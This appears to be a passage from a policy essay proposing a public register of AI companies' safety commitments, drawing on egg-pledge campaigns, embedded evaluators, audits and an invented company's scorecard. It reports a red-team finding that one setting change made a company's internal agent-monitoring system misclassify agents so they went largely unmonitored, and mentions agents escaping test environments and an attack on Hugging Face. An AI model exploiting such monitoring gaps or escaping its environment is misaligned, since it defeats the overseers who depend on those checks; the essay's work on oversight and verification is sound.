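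| Breaches that a company conceals | Employees with legal protection | What they saw at work | The outcome, if an authority acts |

Outside readers can monitor AI safety commitments just by comparing documents online. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards this way, without help from the company.

Testing before release requires much more cooperation. Most outside evaluators have worked through an external connection to the model, so they haven't seen how the company uses and monitors it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators in the company's offices, with access similar to that of its risk staff.

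In March 2026, METR tested part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents by having a staff member attack it for three weeks. The evaluator found that changing one setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone reading only the company's published documents would have been very unlikely to find it.

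Being on site doesn't guarantee investigators enough access. In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

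Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have since committed Anthropic and OpenAI to hosting embedded evaluators, and the register should include both promises. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

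Another of their suggestions could undermine this. They write that a contract could reassure nervous companies by letting them withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. A company could then publish the favourable reports and stop the others. If the register listed every assessment at its start, readers would at least notice the ones that never produced a report.

For security commitments, the public will usually get only the auditor's conclusion, so it needs to know how much the auditor could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level,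 and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Printing the level beside each result would keep readers from mistaking a light check for a thorough one.

Illinois's law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues. If the results become public, they could be entered in the register as verified.

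Checking a promise about computing power is more like accounting. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the records auditors should see. The auditor would need to know the total used in the period and the amount used for safety, and would have to check whether the "safety" label was accurate. Suppose a company used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter and labelled 20 million of them as safety research. If the auditor examined a sample of the labelled hours and found that a tenth had gone to ordinary product work, the better estimate of the share used for safety would be 18%.

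An internal audit team could keep such records in order between visits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer might set one up. The team's figures would still belong in the self-reported column, because the team works for the company.

Auditors and evaluators can miss what a company deliberately hides. An employee may know that someone backdated a test or left an incident out of the files. SB 53 protects some of these employees if they go to the authorities, but the public may never learn what they reported. A register would be a poor place to send such reports, since its keeper has no power to investigate or to stop retaliation. It could record any result that an authority or court published, and mark a promise as disputed if credible accounts appeared in the press.

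### Ten promises by an invented company

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented AI developer, made ten promises in January 2027, all due by the end of that year. In March 2028 its page in the register might look like this:

| Promise | Larkfield's report | Verified result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a safety framework by June | Kept | Kept (outside readers) | Kept on time |
| 2. Publish a system card on the day of every release | Kept | Not kept: one of five cards was 12 days late | Disputed |
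| 3. Let outside evaluators test every major model before release | Kept | Kept (the evaluators) | Kept on time |
| 4. Complete an audit of model-weight security by September | Kept | Kept in November (the auditor) | Kept late |
| 5. Spend 10% of computing power on safety research | Kept | No check | Kept on time |
| 6. Pay outsiders who find ways around its models' safety rules | Kept | Kept (researchers it paid) | Kept on time |
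| 7. Have a board committee review the security audit | Now due in June 2028 | Not kept by the original date | Postponed |
| 8. Delay any model that crosses a danger threshold | Kept | Larkfield added an exception for models no more dangerous than a rival's | Reworded |
| 9. Publish the number of serious incidents every quarter | No longer listed | Larkfield deleted the promise in October | Withdrawn |
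| 10. Train all staff to report safety concerns | Nothing published | No check | Silent |

The fulfilment rate depends on which columns and rows the keeper uses.

| What counts | Kept | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's report, without the withdrawn promise | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Verified results, without the withdrawn promise | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Verified results, with the withdrawn promise | 4 | 10 | 40% |
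| Verified and on time, with the withdrawn promise | 3 | 10 | 30% |

The difference between 78% and 44% comes from the late system card, the unaudited computing share and the reworded promise to delay dangerous models. Larkfield's report contains no outright lie. Larkfield could argue that the late card belonged to an experimental model, and it may believe its own figure for the computing share.

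The 40% is also a minimum. Larkfield may have kept promises 5 and 10, which nobody checked, and it may be right about the late card. If all three were counted as kept, the rate would be 70%. The register should therefore publish the range from 40% to 70%, which would narrow as verifiers settled these three cases.

Even an accurate rate gives all ten promises equal weight. Larkfield verifiably kept four fairly easy promises and weakened the one that might have stopped it from releasing a dangerous model. The keeper could mark promises like that one as critical when the company makes them and show their results above the percentage. Choosing them later would invite arguments about whether the keeper had picked the ones the company broke.

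### The case for copying egg campaigns

A register is only useful if somebody acts on it. Animal campaigners publicly pressured companies that missed their pledges, and people in AI safety have discussed copying them since at least 2023. Proponents argued then that AI safety had respected experts and protest groups, but hardly anyone in between who put steady pressure on particular companies. They wanted nonprofits with permanent staff that would negotiate first and campaign publicly if that failed. They cited about 3,000 animal welfare policies that advocates had won from companies in a decade, as well as activists who had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs.

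The Midas Project has since begun monitoring AI safety commitments. Its founder came from animal advocacy, and one of its early campaigns was against Cognition, a startup that makes an AI coding agent. The group chose Cognition partly because such a small company would struggle to ignore a campaign. Animal groups had grown in a similar way, campaigning against local restaurants before McDonald's.

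Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also used the cage-free example in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He used to run Open Philanthropy and thinks its egg campaigns were probably its most successful programme. He said that companies were far easier to change than laws, and that ten protesters could be enough to win a pledge. He estimated that companies kept about half of their pledges, "maybe more".

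Karnofsky thinks this worked only because cage-free eggs were a cheap way to help animals, and because campaigners would accept improvements that still fell short of good. He wants people to work out similarly cheap steps for AI companies. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in steps that don't slow the company down. But he said he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy.

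The record so far fits his point about cost. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which costs little, but four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause, and pausing could be very expensive. A food company that goes cage-free pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can estimate the cost beforehand. An AI company that delays a model can't know how much business it will lose, so campaigners would have to threaten it with a much greater loss than they would a food company.

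Competition could also give campaigners more power, since a company in a close race has more to lose if its work is disrupted for a few months or key staff leave. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Until someone does, campaigners have more reason to expect success when they ask for disclosure and access than when they ask a company to stop.

### When one company defects

One critic of Karnofsky's comparison argues that AI differs from eggs because a single company can undo the gains. If one grocer goes cage-free, even for a few months, some hens live better regardless of what other grocers do. With AI, all the leading developers might have to keep their promises indefinitely, because one that breaks its promise even briefly could release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

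This is true of some promises but not others. Many AI safety measures reduce the danger from the company's own systems, so their benefits add up much as those of cage-free pledges do. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of its agents in a way that does serious harm. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6% a year. If four of them halve their risk and the fifth does nothing, that chance still falls to 5.9%.

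The objection is much stronger for promises to keep a dangerous ability away from the public. If four developers prevent their models from helping amateurs build weapons but a fifth releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the four prevent little harm, because anyone with bad intentions can use the fifth model. The better comparison for these promises is the Soy Moratorium, which depended on nearly every large buyer refusing soy from the same farms.

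Karnofsky is more hopeful about partial adoption. He argues that the good side usually wins when it has most of the resources, and that responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter dangerous ones. This may be right for some threats, but nobody has tested it at the scale he has in mind. The critic accepts that covering perhaps 60% of the industry at a critical time might still reduce the risk significantly.

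When a promise works only if every developer keeps it, the register should show how many of the developers capable of building such a model are keeping the promise, whether or not they made it. A fulfilment rate would be 80% if four out of five companies kept their promises, even if the fifth company's breach made the other four promises worthless. It would also leave out companies that never made the promise, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which aren't among the Seoul signatories.

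### Requests too vague to check

A former egg campaigner raised a different problem in 2023: companies readily make vague promises but resist precise ones, and AI safety advocates had few precise requests to make. Before they could ask a company to accept outside audits, they had to decide what counted as an audit, who could carry it out and which models it covered.

Chicken welfare campaigners faced a similar problem. They wanted farms to use slower-growing breeds but didn't yet know which were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. AI companies could similarly promise to run the tests that an independent body approves and to publish the results. This would let them commit before the science is settled, without letting them choose the easiest tests.

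AI had no such certifier in 2023, and it still has none that is generally accepted. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body in September. That body could take the role if the companies didn't control its decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee them. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

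The objection is weaker than it was, because advocates now make more precise requests. A company can promise to let embedded evaluators examine how it monitors and restricts its internal agents and whether its models behave as intended, and to publish their report every quarter. An outsider could easily check whether the report had appeared. Deciding whether the evaluators had enough access would take more judgement, though they could say in the report whether they did.

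### No hens to count

Researchers checked egg and forest pledges against facts the companies didn't control. According to the European Commission's *Market Situation for Eggs* (2026), about 143 million of the EU's 401 million laying hens (36%) lived in cages in 2025. The count uses a 2020 figure for Greece.

Suppliers can provide another outside check. At the poultry industry's largest trade show, a visitor from Open Philanthropy asked manufacturers of hen housing about their sales, and almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. A farmer can't expand a caged flock for long without buying cages, so the manufacturers' answers are useful evidence even though they came from conversations.

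AI safety commitments can be only partly monitored from outside the company. Chip makers and cloud companies know how much computing power a developer buys, but not how the developer divides it among its teams. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but can't see how the company used it internally before then. They can also count public incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Incident counts are hard to interpret because a company that looks harder will find more incidents. If one developer reports 20 escapes from its test environments and another reports two, the second may be safer or may have weaker monitoring. An evaluator inside both companies could compare their monitoring by staging the same set of harmless escapes at each and recording how many the company caught. A company that caught 18 of 20 would have better monitoring than one that caught five, regardless of how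 many incidents each had reported. This test would measure only one safeguard, not the overall danger, so AI safety would still lack a measure as simple as the share of hens in cages.

### Models that change within weeks

Farmers take years to replace their barns, so a yearly report on cage-free eggs is seldom badly out of date. AI companies change their systems much faster. OpenAI, for example, went from a preview of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about three months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

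They suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the register, a verified result for one model would expire when the company released a substantially different one or changed the safeguard the auditor had tested. The entry would then return to "no check", which would not imply that the company had done anything wrong. Matters that change slowly, such as how a board oversees safety, could wait for a periodic review.

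Frequent releases also give outsiders more chances to learn how reliable a company is. Walmart's 2016 egg pledge fell due only once, nine years later. A promise to publish a system card falls due with every model, so a developer with five releases a year would build up a record within months. This works only for promises that come due routinely, whereas a promise to pause might not be tested until it mattered most.

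### What monitoring costs, and who could pay

The register would cost less than the rest of the monitoring, because the work is mostly reading, archiving and writing to companies, and much of the daily comparison of documents could be automated. As an illustration, five staff at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1 million a year.

Evaluators inside companies would cost much more. If each of the six signatories of the Joint Commitment hosted four full-time evaluators at $400,000 each, the total would be $9.6 million a year, or $1.6 million per company. The cost per company would be at most about 0.3% of yearly revenue for any developer that qualifies as large under SB 53. Computing power for the evaluators' tests would add to the total.

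Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to burden evaluators more than developers, because few organisations are qualified to do them. Those organisations might have to take staff away from testing models before release. Developers would also need staff to vet the evaluators, set up secure equipment and answer questions, though they already do much of this for new employees.

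However, a company can save money if an evaluator finds a flaw before it causes an incident. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The potential savings give developers some reason to pay for checks on their own systems, but much less reason to pay someone to report publicly when they break their promises.

The funding should therefore differ by task. Companies could pay for audits and embedded evaluators through a common fund like the one in Gujarat, with someone else assigning the auditors and evaluators to companies. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers, investors and philanthropists help pay for independent studies of how good the audits are. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, and would benefit from more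 demand for that work. The state would have to pay to investigate reports from protected employees, as it does for other law enforcement.

The register should take no money from the companies in it. Governments could fund it, as Brazil's government funded the forest maps behind the Soy Moratorium, but a government that had brokered a promise might not want to publicize that the promise had failed. Foundations could also fund it, but some have ties to AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, would be a natural candidate, but its cofounder Karnofsky now works for a company whose promises the register would track. A register that took the foundation's money would need to disclose that connection and give the foundation no say over any company's status.
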